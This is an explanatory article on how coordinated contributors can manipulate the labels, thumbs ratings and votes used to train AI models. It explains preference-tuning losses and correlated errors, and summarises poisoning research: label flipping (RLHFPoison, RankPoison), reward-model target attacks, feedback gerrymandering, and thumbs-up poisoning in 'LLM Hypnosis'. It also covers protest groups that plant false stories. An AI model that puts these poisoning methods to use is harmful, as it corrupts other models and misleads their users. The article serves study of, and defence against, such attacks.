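# Resistance of crowdsourced labelling and feedback to coordinated manipulation

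## How people's labels and feedback reach an AI model

Organisations that build AI systems depend on judgments from large numbers of people outside the organisation. Some of these people are paid to label pictures or compare two answers. Others click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, vote for the better of two models on a public website, or rate what other users have written. The organisations use these judgments to train their systems, test them, or both. Any contributor can submit dishonest judgments, and people who act together may be able to change what a system learns, so that it recommends their product, repeats a false story or stops treating some kind of message as spam. Researchers who study resistance to coordinated manipulation try to work out how much influence a group of a given size can have, and what limits it.

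A *contributor* is anyone outside the developer's staff who supplies a label, rating, vote or comparison, paid or unpaid. The *developer* is the organisation that collects the contributions and trains or runs the system. A *coordinated group* is a set of contributors, or of accounts run by one party, that follows a common plan to shift an outcome. The group's *share* is its fraction of some total, and it can vary greatly depending on which total is used. Forty people are a negligible fraction of a service's million users, but they are half of the raters on an obscure medicine if only eighty people, including them, ever rate the service's answers about it.

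### Four kinds of contribution

Paid annotators do the most organised work. They label items ("spam", "not spam") or pick the better of two outputs. Anthropic hires such workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Some of this work is highly skilled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company had experienced professionals create examples of real office work. The developer or its platform chooses the tasks, can give the same item to several people, and can stop paying annotators who do poor work.

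Ordinary users contribute by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer. They are unpaid and choose which answers to rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information that its "users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate" as one of the three main sources of information for its models.

Sites such as Chatbot Arena publicly rank AI models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. These votes first affect a model's reputation. They can also affect the model itself if its developer trains on votes the site has released or tunes the next version to rank higher.

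Volunteers also rate content. On the social network X, for example, they judge whether explanatory notes on other people's posts are helpful. A *combining rule*, the procedure that turns many judgments into one label, score or training signal, can then determine what the public sees without involving a language model. The same ratings can later serve as training data.

### One thumbs-up, from click to release

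Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the side effects of a drug, reads the answer and clicks thumbs up. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) write this record as a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a rating $f$, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response, so the user can influence its text only through the prompt, for example by asking for particular words. When collecting ratings, the developer can require an account, cap ratings per account or discard ratings from accounts that look automated.

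In paid work, the next stage is assigning tasks. This gives the developer a good deal of control, because a group cannot easily arrange for its members to get the same item. A thumbs-up skips this stage, because the user chooses the item by asking the question. The model wrote the answer for that one conversation, so the user's rating is probably the only one it will ever get.

A developer can change this by having a second person review the user's feedback. At Google, specially trained teams review feedback and the conversations attached to it, according to the company's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Reviewers also assess whether answers in a subset of chats were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. When a rated conversation is reviewed in this way, the rating may matter mainly because it drew a reviewer's attention.

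The developer then combines the judgments. If five people label the same picture, it can take a majority vote. That isn't possible when each of a million conversations has only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so most of the combining happens during training. Training adjusts one set of model weights to fit all the ratings at once, so ratings on similar prompts affect the same behaviour. An outsider can increase their influence on that behaviour by rating many similar conversations. The developer decides how much user ratings count overall compared with its other signals.

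Developers filter labels before training on them, and often before combining them. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of image generators get their preference data from platforms that test labellers on items with known answers, or *gold questions*, and keep a trust score for each person. Further filters select comparisons by how clear the preference was, by the quality of the text and by diversity. Some developers use an AI model's judgement instead of a human comparison. Little of this applies neatly to a thumbs-up on a private conversation, which has no known answer to check against. The nearest equivalent is an *audit*, in which the developer judges a sample of rated conversations itself.

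OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of training and the stages after it. The company published it after withdrawing an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and trains it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The model then writes answers to prompts, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Contributors influence the signal for what users like, and OpenAI sets the relative weights of all the signals.

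Outsiders can influence the model a second time during testing. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has its own experts talk to the new model, and runs safety evaluations that can block a launch. It then runs a small A/B test in which some users get the new version, and compares the two versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If members of a coordinated group fell into that sample, they would be rating a model that earlier ratings had helped to shape. Staff decide whether to release the model and can reverse the release afterwards. OpenAI keeps collecting feedback throughout, and users' clicks on the new model become material for the next one.

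### How ratings change the model

*Preference tuning* is the general name for training a model to produce the outputs that people rated higher. Its best-known form goes through a *reward model*, a separate model that the developer trains on people's comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score $r$. Training looks for scores that make this loss as small as possible:

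$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contributor preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that each will be preferred. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 75 prefer the first. If no other data affects the pair, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(75/25)$, about 1.10. If ten of the 75 changed sides, the gap would shrink to $\ln(65/35)$, about 0.62. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, based on the features they share with answers that people did compare.

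*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses those scores. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model towards

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen copy from before, and KL for a measure of how far the two have drifted apart. The developer sets $\beta$, the price of drifting. With a high $\beta$ the model stays close to its old behaviour, whatever the reward model favours. The method is now common outside chatbots as well: all five image generators in the survey by Duan and colleagues that have had public technical reports since August 2025 use RLHF, in the broad sense that includes the direct method below. They also argue that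 the loop can amplify a slight distortion in the reward model, because each round of updates pushes the generator further in the same direction.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

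This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but it replaces the score with how much more or less probable the model makes an answer than the frozen copy does. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Both losses need pairs, and a thumbs-up concerns one answer. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses, works on single ratings. Hilel and colleagues, who use it in all their experiments, write it as

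$$\text{loss}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \sigma\left(f\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - z_0(x)\right]\right)\right]$$

with $f$ the rating and $z_0$ a baseline, the model's overall drift from the frozen copy on that prompt. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and leave the baseline at zero. Before training, every rating contributes a loss of 0.5. If the model comes to give an approved answer ten times its former probability, the loss on that rating drops to about 0.44. Had the user clicked thumbs down, the same tenfold rise would have pushed it up to 0.56, so training moves the other way.

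### What developers disclose about user feedback

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it teaches its models partly by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". It added a reward signal based on this feedback to the April 2025 update.

The companies' current policies mostly state what they may do with feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down submits the entire conversation, and OpenAI may train on it even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may also train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. If a user has turned off the setting that saves chats, Google collects the last 24 hours of them along with the feedback. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

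Anthropic cuts the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects privacy, but it also removes the simplest way to count how many ratings came from one person. Any per-person limit would have to apply before the link is cut or rely on a substitute identifier. Neither company describes such a limit in these notices.

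Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of their models' training content, and since 2 August 2026 they risk fines if they do not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary must disclose whether user interactions were used in training, what type of data they were, and which services they came from. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, but not on interactions with the model itself, which was not yet on the market. It does not mention thumbs ratings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, states that chats users report through "thumbs and feedback buttons" may be used in training. Google lists chats with Gemini and, separately, human-preference data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), but does not say whose preferences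 those are.

AIAL, a research group, grades these summaries from A+ to F. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, it gives all three a C or C+ for transparency and lists 46 other models for which it could find no summary. Google told Stanford CRFM, a research centre, that it acquires data by "most of these industry methods", and CRFM gave that answer zero points in its *Google Transparency Report*.

In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say how many ratings they used in training, what fraction of the training examples those ratings made up, or how much weight they had relative to other signals. They also do not say whether they train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly, as KTO does, or use them to build a reward model first. They describe no cap on ratings from one account and no filter for accounts that rate in concert, though such protections may well exist, since a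 company has good reason to hide the details of a filter from the people it targets. Outsiders who want to estimate what five hundred coordinated accounts could do therefore have to assume what share of the training examples those accounts supply, as Hilel and colleagues did when they let the attacker supply 10 per cent in their first tests.

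## How coordinated manipulation differs from error, bias and honest disagreement

Any large collection of ratings contains wrong ones, and most of them have innocent causes. People misread questions, get bored, share prejudices and disagree in good faith. A developer that treats all of this as an attack will throw away useful judgments. But treating an attack as ordinary noise is also a mistake, because an attack won't average out.

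*Coordinated manipulation* occurs when contributors follow a common plan and choose judgments for their effect on the outcome rather than to report what they think. Two hundred fake accounts run by one person automatically follow a common plan. Even true answers can be chosen for their effect. Someone who labels easy items correctly to build up a good record, and lies once the record is good enough, has chosen both the true and the false answers this way.

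### Mistakes, shared tastes, careless work and lone saboteurs

Random error, such as a misclick or overlooking the word "not", meets neither condition. Shared bias doesn't either, though it pushes many people the same way. If most raters find long answers more convincing than short ones, they will reward padding, but each will be reporting a real preference. Honest disagreement differs from both because there may be no mistake. When 60 people call a joke harmless and 40 call it offensive, the developer may need to know about that split.

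Careless and cheating workers usually want to be paid for less effort and don't care what the model learns. One contractor, who had rated outputs for several AI companies, reported sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one to sabotage the training (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The random choices were careless work, while the sabotage met the second condition but not the first, since the contractor was acting alone. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

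A single self-interested person can also misreport without wanting to damage anything. Suppose someone thinks an answer deserves six out of ten but expects everyone else to give it nine. By rating it one instead of six, they pull the average closer to six. How far this exaggeration moves the result depends on how the ratings are combined.

### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose nine people label a message as spam or not spam, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

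$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.7^{j}\,0.3^{9-j} \approx 0.90$$

With 101 such people the figure passes 99.99 per cent. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. If voters are independent and better than chance, their majority vote becomes more reliable as more of them vote. If all nine instead copy their answer from one source that is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, even with a thousand more copiers.

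Most real cases fall in between. In a group of 100 contributors, suppose 70 judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the other 30, counting a tie as a failure.

| What the other 30 do | Average votes for the right answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge independently, like the 70 | 70 | over 99.9% |
| Click at random | 64 | 99.8% |
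| All copy one source that is right 70% of the time | 70 | 81% |
| All vote for the wrong answer | 49 | 35% |

Thirty people clicking at random do almost no harm, but thirty voting together for the wrong answer usually win or force a tie. They can do this although they are well under half the voters, because honest contributors' mistakes add the other votes they need. Thirty people who all copy the same answer are as accurate on average as everyone else, but they still make the majority much less reliable because when one of them is wrong, they all are.

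A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If $k$ people judge the same items and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With no correlation that gives $k$ votes, and with perfect correlation one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families of models. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per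 cent. At that correlation no number of extra models can bring the total above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6 votes. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators, on this and two similar datasets, ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors are correlated too, but less so.

Nobody coordinated those nine models. A developer can therefore infer from correlated errors that its contributors' judgments are not independent, but not whether the cause is a plan, a shared bias or a common source.

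### A campaign in which everyone votes sincerely

Suppose 60 users rate a chatbot's answers about a rare disease, and 36 of them approve. A patients' association then asks its members to try the chatbot and say what they think. Forty do, and all of them disapprove. Approval drops from 60 per cent to 36 per cent, although nobody has given a false rating.

The members followed a common plan only in taking part. Each gave the rating they would have given anyway, so the campaign does not meet the second condition and is not manipulation in the sense used here. It still leaves the developer with a poor estimate of what users in general think. The usual remedy is to give some groups' ratings more or less weight. Deleting the forty ratings would discard real opinions, possibly the best-informed ones.

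A rival drug company could pay forty people to leave the same thumbs-down ratings that forty patients might leave honestly. The developer could not tell the two groups apart from the ratings alone. It would need other evidence, such as the recruiting message, a record of payments, or answers to questions on which patients and paid raters would probably differ.

Votes and complaints on social media raise the same difficulty. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found supporters and opponents of AI using voting and reporting tools against each other. Someone who votes down a post because they dislike it is voting sincerely, but someone who reports it while knowing that it broke no rule is choosing the report for its effect. If a group agrees to file such reports, the reports are both insincere and coordinated.

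### Protest groups that poison text

Some protest groups meet both conditions openly. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, states on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that gather text from the web, to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs.

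Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of Poison Fountain's code samples. Even so, 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public filtering procedure for training code, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code. They also searched sources of training text for the output of such tools. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held 564 documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. FineWeb, a released training dataset, held one page, which came from a different tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. So the material does reach training data, but these counts are tiny and do not show that any model became worse.

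A Reddit group called r/poisonai invents news stories for AI systems to repeat. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him, and the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that he was dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed this partly to the coordinated posts and partly to the AI combining sources poorly. The story probably came from search results rather than a model's training data, because DuckDuckGo uses models that other companies have already trained, and Dellinger's article appeared on 25 June, 18 days after the invented date of death.

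Both groups write text for machines to collect, rather than submitting labels, ratings or votes. Their successes are therefore limited evidence about feedback, because a developer can restrict who rates its answers and how often, but anyone can publish a web page. Protesters seem to focus mostly on material that machines collect. In the Reddit communities about the conflict over AI, Zhang and colleagues found that 55.8 per cent of the anti-AI actions people discussed or reported were aimed at crawlers or training data. The most common method was altering images so that models learn badly from them. Only 4.6 per cent of all actions involved data poisoning.

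### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Paid raters can produce correlated errors without intending to influence a model. Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors had been fired from work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", and some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Mercor, which hires such workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

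These contractors had no common plan. One who had been fired said they had just needed "a little boost". But if thirty raters in a hundred ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, they act like the copiers in the table above. Agreement between raters would probably rise, and a developer that measures quality by agreement might conclude that the work had improved.

Having the raters use different chatbots would help only a little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of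 the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

Language model suggestions also affect raters who make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled items on which opinions differ, and some of the annotators saw a model's suggestions. Those who did were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from unassisted annotators.

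Employers can only partly prevent this. The reviewers in Cox's report look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and their instructions tell them not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Checking the wording does not help when a rater has only clicked on one of two answers. Researchers have reduced AI-assisted responses, but not eliminated them, by disabling copy and paste, showing questions as images and explicitly forbidding chatbots, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026).

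### A collector who steers honest answers

In the cases so far, contributors chose what to judge, or the developer assigned the items without trying to influence the result. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied what happens when every contributor is honest but the person assigning the items wants a particular outcome. They call this person the collector.

In their opening example, Alice and Bob can each judge one chatbot response. One response is about health and the other about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health responses unsafe and less likely to call political ones unsafe. At first Alice has the political response and Bob the health one. If the collector swaps them, both responses become more likely to be judged unsafe. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of saying "unsafe" on their stricter subject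 and a 30 per cent chance on the other. The swap then raises the expected number of unsafe verdicts from 0.6 to 1.6. Alice still supplies half of all the judgments, but her share of the health judgments rises from zero to 100 per cent.

In the experiments, the collector had to keep every person's workload and every item's number of judges unchanged. For some of the data, the number of judges from each demographic group also had to stay the same. The collector could see people's past judgments and the new items, but not the new judgments. A program predicted each person's judgment of each new item by starting from what people in general would say and adjusting for how that person had differed from the crowd on similar items. The collector then chose the permitted assignment with the highest total of predicted "unsafe" judgments. Because workloads were fixed, someone who was strict about everything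 would judge the same number of items under any assignment, so the collector could only exploit people who were stricter about some subjects than others.

Liu and colleagues simulated this using existing judgments from the DICES datasets, which record whether people found chatbot responses safe. In the smaller dataset, 104 people each judged 3 of 104 training items, with three judges per item. The researchers trained a language model on the average judgment for each item and counted how many new responses it flagged as unsafe. They compared it with models trained on six random assignments of people to items, made without using anyone's judgments.

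| DICES data | People | Judgments per person | Change in unsafe flags, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, first split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 (48.5 to 76.7) |
| Smaller set, second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 (0.05 to 12.7) |
| Larger set, 144 training items | 144 | 3 | +8.9 (5.0 to 13.1) |
| Larger set, 432 training items | 144 | 9 | +6.1 (−2.6 to 14.1) |

The two splits of the smaller set have the same people and workloads and differ only in which items were used for training and testing, so the first result is a poor guide to what a collector could usually achieve. A second language model gave the same uneven pattern, with shifts of 37 and 2.4 points. Even the direction of the effect in the last row is uncertain, because the steered model flagged 5.5 points fewer responses when compared with two other random assignments, which the researchers had tried first. Models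 trained on different random assignments of that data disagreed with one another on 13 per cent of decisions even without steering.

The results for the Road data were steadier. In this dataset, 48 people had rated how hazardous short driving videos looked, and the collector chose 18 of 288 training videos for each person. With the more accurate of two image models, steering upwards raised the predicted ratings by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.5. The proportion of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

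Two controls tested whether personal histories were responsible. In one, the collector planned with each person's history swapped for somebody else's. Using the correct histories moved the scores 4.8 points further up, or 4.2 further down, than using the swapped ones. The other control left each person with their own history but shuffled which videos their unusual ratings belonged to. The gap between the upward and downward models, 7.0 points with intact histories, then disappeared. The collector's power came from knowing what kind of content each person was strict about. The gap also grew with the length of the record, from 2.3 points when the collector could link 16 past ratings to each person to 4.9 points with 64. Cutting the link between ratings and identities, as Anthropic does with user feedback, would make this kind of steering harder.

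Liu and colleagues also worked out how far a collector can make honest answers misrepresent a population. In the smallest case of their theorem, 27 people rank three options and split 15 to 12 on each pair of options. Each person compares one pair, so each pair gets nine answers. If the population's rankings fit the theorem's construction, the collector can assign people to pairs so that the minority view wins six to three on all three pairs. This depends on opinion being closely divided. If 23 of the 27 agreed about a pair, only four people would disagree, too few to form a majority of the nine answers.

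Reassignment sometimes cannot produce the target outcome, but when it can, it does not take many more changes than falsifying answers. The researchers set 120 target outcomes on the DICES data and gave themselves access to all the judgments, including those hidden from the collector. They could not reach 29 of the targets by reassignment. In the 87 reachable cases that needed any change, the number of new assignments was between one and two times the number of answers that a cheat would have had to flip.

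Limiting the collector's control over assignments is a partial remedy. When a random procedure fixed half of the Road assignments in advance, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, with no loss of ratings. Another rule fixed how many videos of each broad type a person judged. It narrowed the gap by about 1.5 to 2 points compared with rules that grouped the videos in other ways, but a similar rule for the DICES conversations had no clear benefit.

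Under the two conditions, none of this is coordinated manipulation by contributors, because they have no plan and say what they think. The person with the plan works for the developer or a company it has hired, so checking the contributors for dishonesty would find nothing. The developer would have to examine who judged which items and what the person assigning them knew. Users who rate their own conversations don't have a collector, but an organised group could imitate one by asking each member to rate only the subjects on which their sincere opinion helps the cause.

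### Attackers or people pursuing their interests

The two conditions describe only a method, although the word "manipulation" suggests wrongdoing. Researchers disagree about how to regard the people who use this method. Most work on attacks against machine learning comes from computer security, where the group is the adversary and the developer's system is what needs protection. For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues read the social impact statements that researchers in this field had attached to their papers for NeurIPS 2020, a major AI conference. Most of the researchers assumed that robustness is desirable whatever a system's purpose, and that attackers are bad and defenders good. Albert and colleagues object that this leaves little room for people who attack a system to escape surveillance. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) likewise urges researchers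 to talk with protesters and others who attack systems for socially beneficial reasons.

Some newer work takes the group's point of view. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, describe a "collective" whose members follow shared instructions for changing their own data to achieve a common goal on a company's platform. In tests on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing website, they found that a very small fraction of participants could have considerable influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places this work in a tradition that treats people's data as bargaining power, which they can use by withholding it in a "data strike" or changing it together. The techniques overlap with those of attackers, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) acknowledges that, from a security point of view, its subject is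 closest to targeted poisoning, the alteration of training data to get a specific result.

The case for the collective is strongest when its members have to live with the system's decisions and have no other say in them. Freelancers, for example, may have no say over the software that sorts their résumés. The case weakens when the harm falls on other people. Someone who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was alive had no part in the quarrel between r/poisonai and the AI companies. Companies also use the same methods for profit. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit community for biohackers to influence the two services' answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

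Platforms have to decide what counts as manipulation, and their reasons may have little to do with AI. Reddit told AdNews that it looks for coordinated fake behaviour and removes it. But it had taken no action against r/poisonai, because the group's posts are clearly satire and so would not generally count as misleading under its policy.

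## How a group can change a model through labels and votes

How much a group can change a model depends on what its members control. A paid annotator usually receives two finished answers and decides only which is better. A chatbot user writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who contributes to a public dataset may write the prompt, both answers and the label. Researchers have tested all three cases by training models on *poisoned examples*, which are examples someone supplied or altered to change the model's behaviour. The researchers made these examples themselves, so their results show what a group could do with a given share of the data, but not how easily it could get that share.

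### Flipping labels

An annotator who controls only the label can flip it, marking the worse answer as better. Each flip changes the margin by two, because it takes a judgment from one answer and gives it to the other. Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one 1,000 times and prefer the short one 600 times. If the answers differ only in length, the best-fitting reward model gives the short one a lead of $\ln(600/400)$, about 0.41. A group that flips 50 of those 600 labels, 5 per cent of all 1,000, halves the lead to about 0.20. With 100 flips the lead disappears, and reinforcement learning no longer pushes the model towards short answers. In direct preference optimisation, a flipped pair directly raises the probability of the worse answer.

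Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, ran an early experiment of this kind on LLaMA-7B, a small language model. They wanted to make its answers longer, which costs customers more when a company charges by the amount of text. The dataset recorded which of two answers annotators had judged less harmful. The researchers flipped 5 per cent of the labels, chosen at random from comparisons in which annotators had favoured the shorter answer. The reward model trained on the original labels scored the longer answer higher in 41.5 per cent of test pairs, and the one trained on the altered labels did so in 46.1 per cent, roughly the increase expected from the number of flips. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 63 to 74 tokens (words or pieces of words). The flips also raised the proportion of harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 per cent, which the researchers had not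 wanted.

Making a model more harmful in general takes far more flipped labels. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by flipping labels without changing the prompts. Flipping 25 per cent of the labels, chosen for their influence on training, had about the same effect as flipping 50 per cent at random, which leaves the labels with no information about which answer is better. The researchers considered even 25 per cent impractical for a real attacker.

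### Choosing which labels to flip

Wang and colleagues found that choosing which labels to flip had a much larger effect than flipping the same number at random. Their method, RankPoison, favours comparisons in which the two answers differ greatly in length but little in safety. With 5 per cent of labels flipped this way, the final model wrote longer answers than the clean model on 73.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 57.1 per cent for random flips. The share of harmful answers rose only to 9.9 per cent. When they chose flips that favoured exclamation marks instead, the marks appeared in 76.3 per cent of responses, up from 1.7 per cent.

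Five per cent of the dataset's roughly 330,000 comparisons would be about 16,500 labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needed far fewer because it aimed to change the score of only one answer. The researchers took the answer that a clean reward model had scored lowest and flipped labels on comparisons involving similar answers. Flipping 0.3 per cent of a 30,000-pair dataset, about 90 labels, promoted that answer over others with a 100 per cent success rate. Demoting the highest-scoring answer was just as easy.

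They then used poisoned reward models to train a language model, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. When trained on clean data, the model chose that answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It chose the answer 93 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of labels flipped, and 99 per cent of the time with 5 per cent flipped. These figures come from a single run because training was expensive.

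The dataset made the attack easier because many of its answers were identical or similar, so flips on different comparisons could all push the same score. But in simulations of robots learning to move, the attack's success rate for two of the three robots was only just over 50 per cent, even when the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels. A percentage of poisoned labels is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the data.

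Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, as did Wu and colleagues in the setting most favourable to the attacker. Annotators can flip only the labels on items they receive. If 90 useful comparisons are scattered among 30,000 and the developer assigns each one to a random annotator, a group that does 5 per cent of the labelling will receive four or five of them on average. To get all 90, the group would need to include nearly the whole workforce, or an insider who can edit the dataset.

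Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out a minimum number of flips mathematically. ("Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training.) They studied direct preference optimisation for a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of an answer's features. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, a vector that gives the direction and strength of the push from the data. Flipping comparison $i$ changes this vector by

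$$o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

where $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer won, $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $\beta$ is the setting that appears in the training loss. The change is the same whatever state the model is in, so the effects of several flips simply add up.

Now imagine that the model is already in the state the group wants. The clean data would push it away with some gradient $g^{\dagger}$, and the flips have to cancel that push. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so one flip can contribute at most $2\beta$. If the group will accept a remaining push of size $\varepsilon$, the number of flips $|\mathcal{F}|$ must satisfy

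$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a push of size 30 and no tolerance, the group needs at least 150 flips. It may need many more, because their combined effect must have the right direction as well as the right size. If none of the comparisons involve a feature that the group wants to change, no set of flips can teach the model anything about it.

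In the formula, a lower $\beta$ weakens each flip, but the push from the clean data also depends on $\beta$, so weaker flips don't necessarily protect the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found in their experiments that models with a lower $\beta$ were easier to poison, since training could take them further from their starting point. Yang and colleagues' result is also exact only for the simplified model. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip generally changes during training.

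### Writing a prompt and rating the answer

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary chatbot user who can send prompts and click thumbs up or down but cannot access the training data or the developer's systems. The developer periodically trains the model on all users' ratings, including the attacker's.

An attacker can reward a false claim only if the model sometimes makes it, and a thumbs-up changes the model very little if it already makes the claim almost every time. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, and approves the false one or disapproves the accurate one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation then makes the false statement more probable after that request. Because the same weights produce every answer, some of the change carries over to ordinary conversations. The attacker can increase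 this effect by adding an ordinary question about the subject to the request.

In the main experiment, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The poisoned examples contained false claims about invented animals, one called a "wag". The researchers then asked the model questions with two possible answers, a sensible one and the invented one.

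| Training data | How often the model chose the invented answer |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% |
| Ratings from an ordinary user, two forms of the attack | 51% and 65% |
| Poisoned examples written directly into the training data | 97% |

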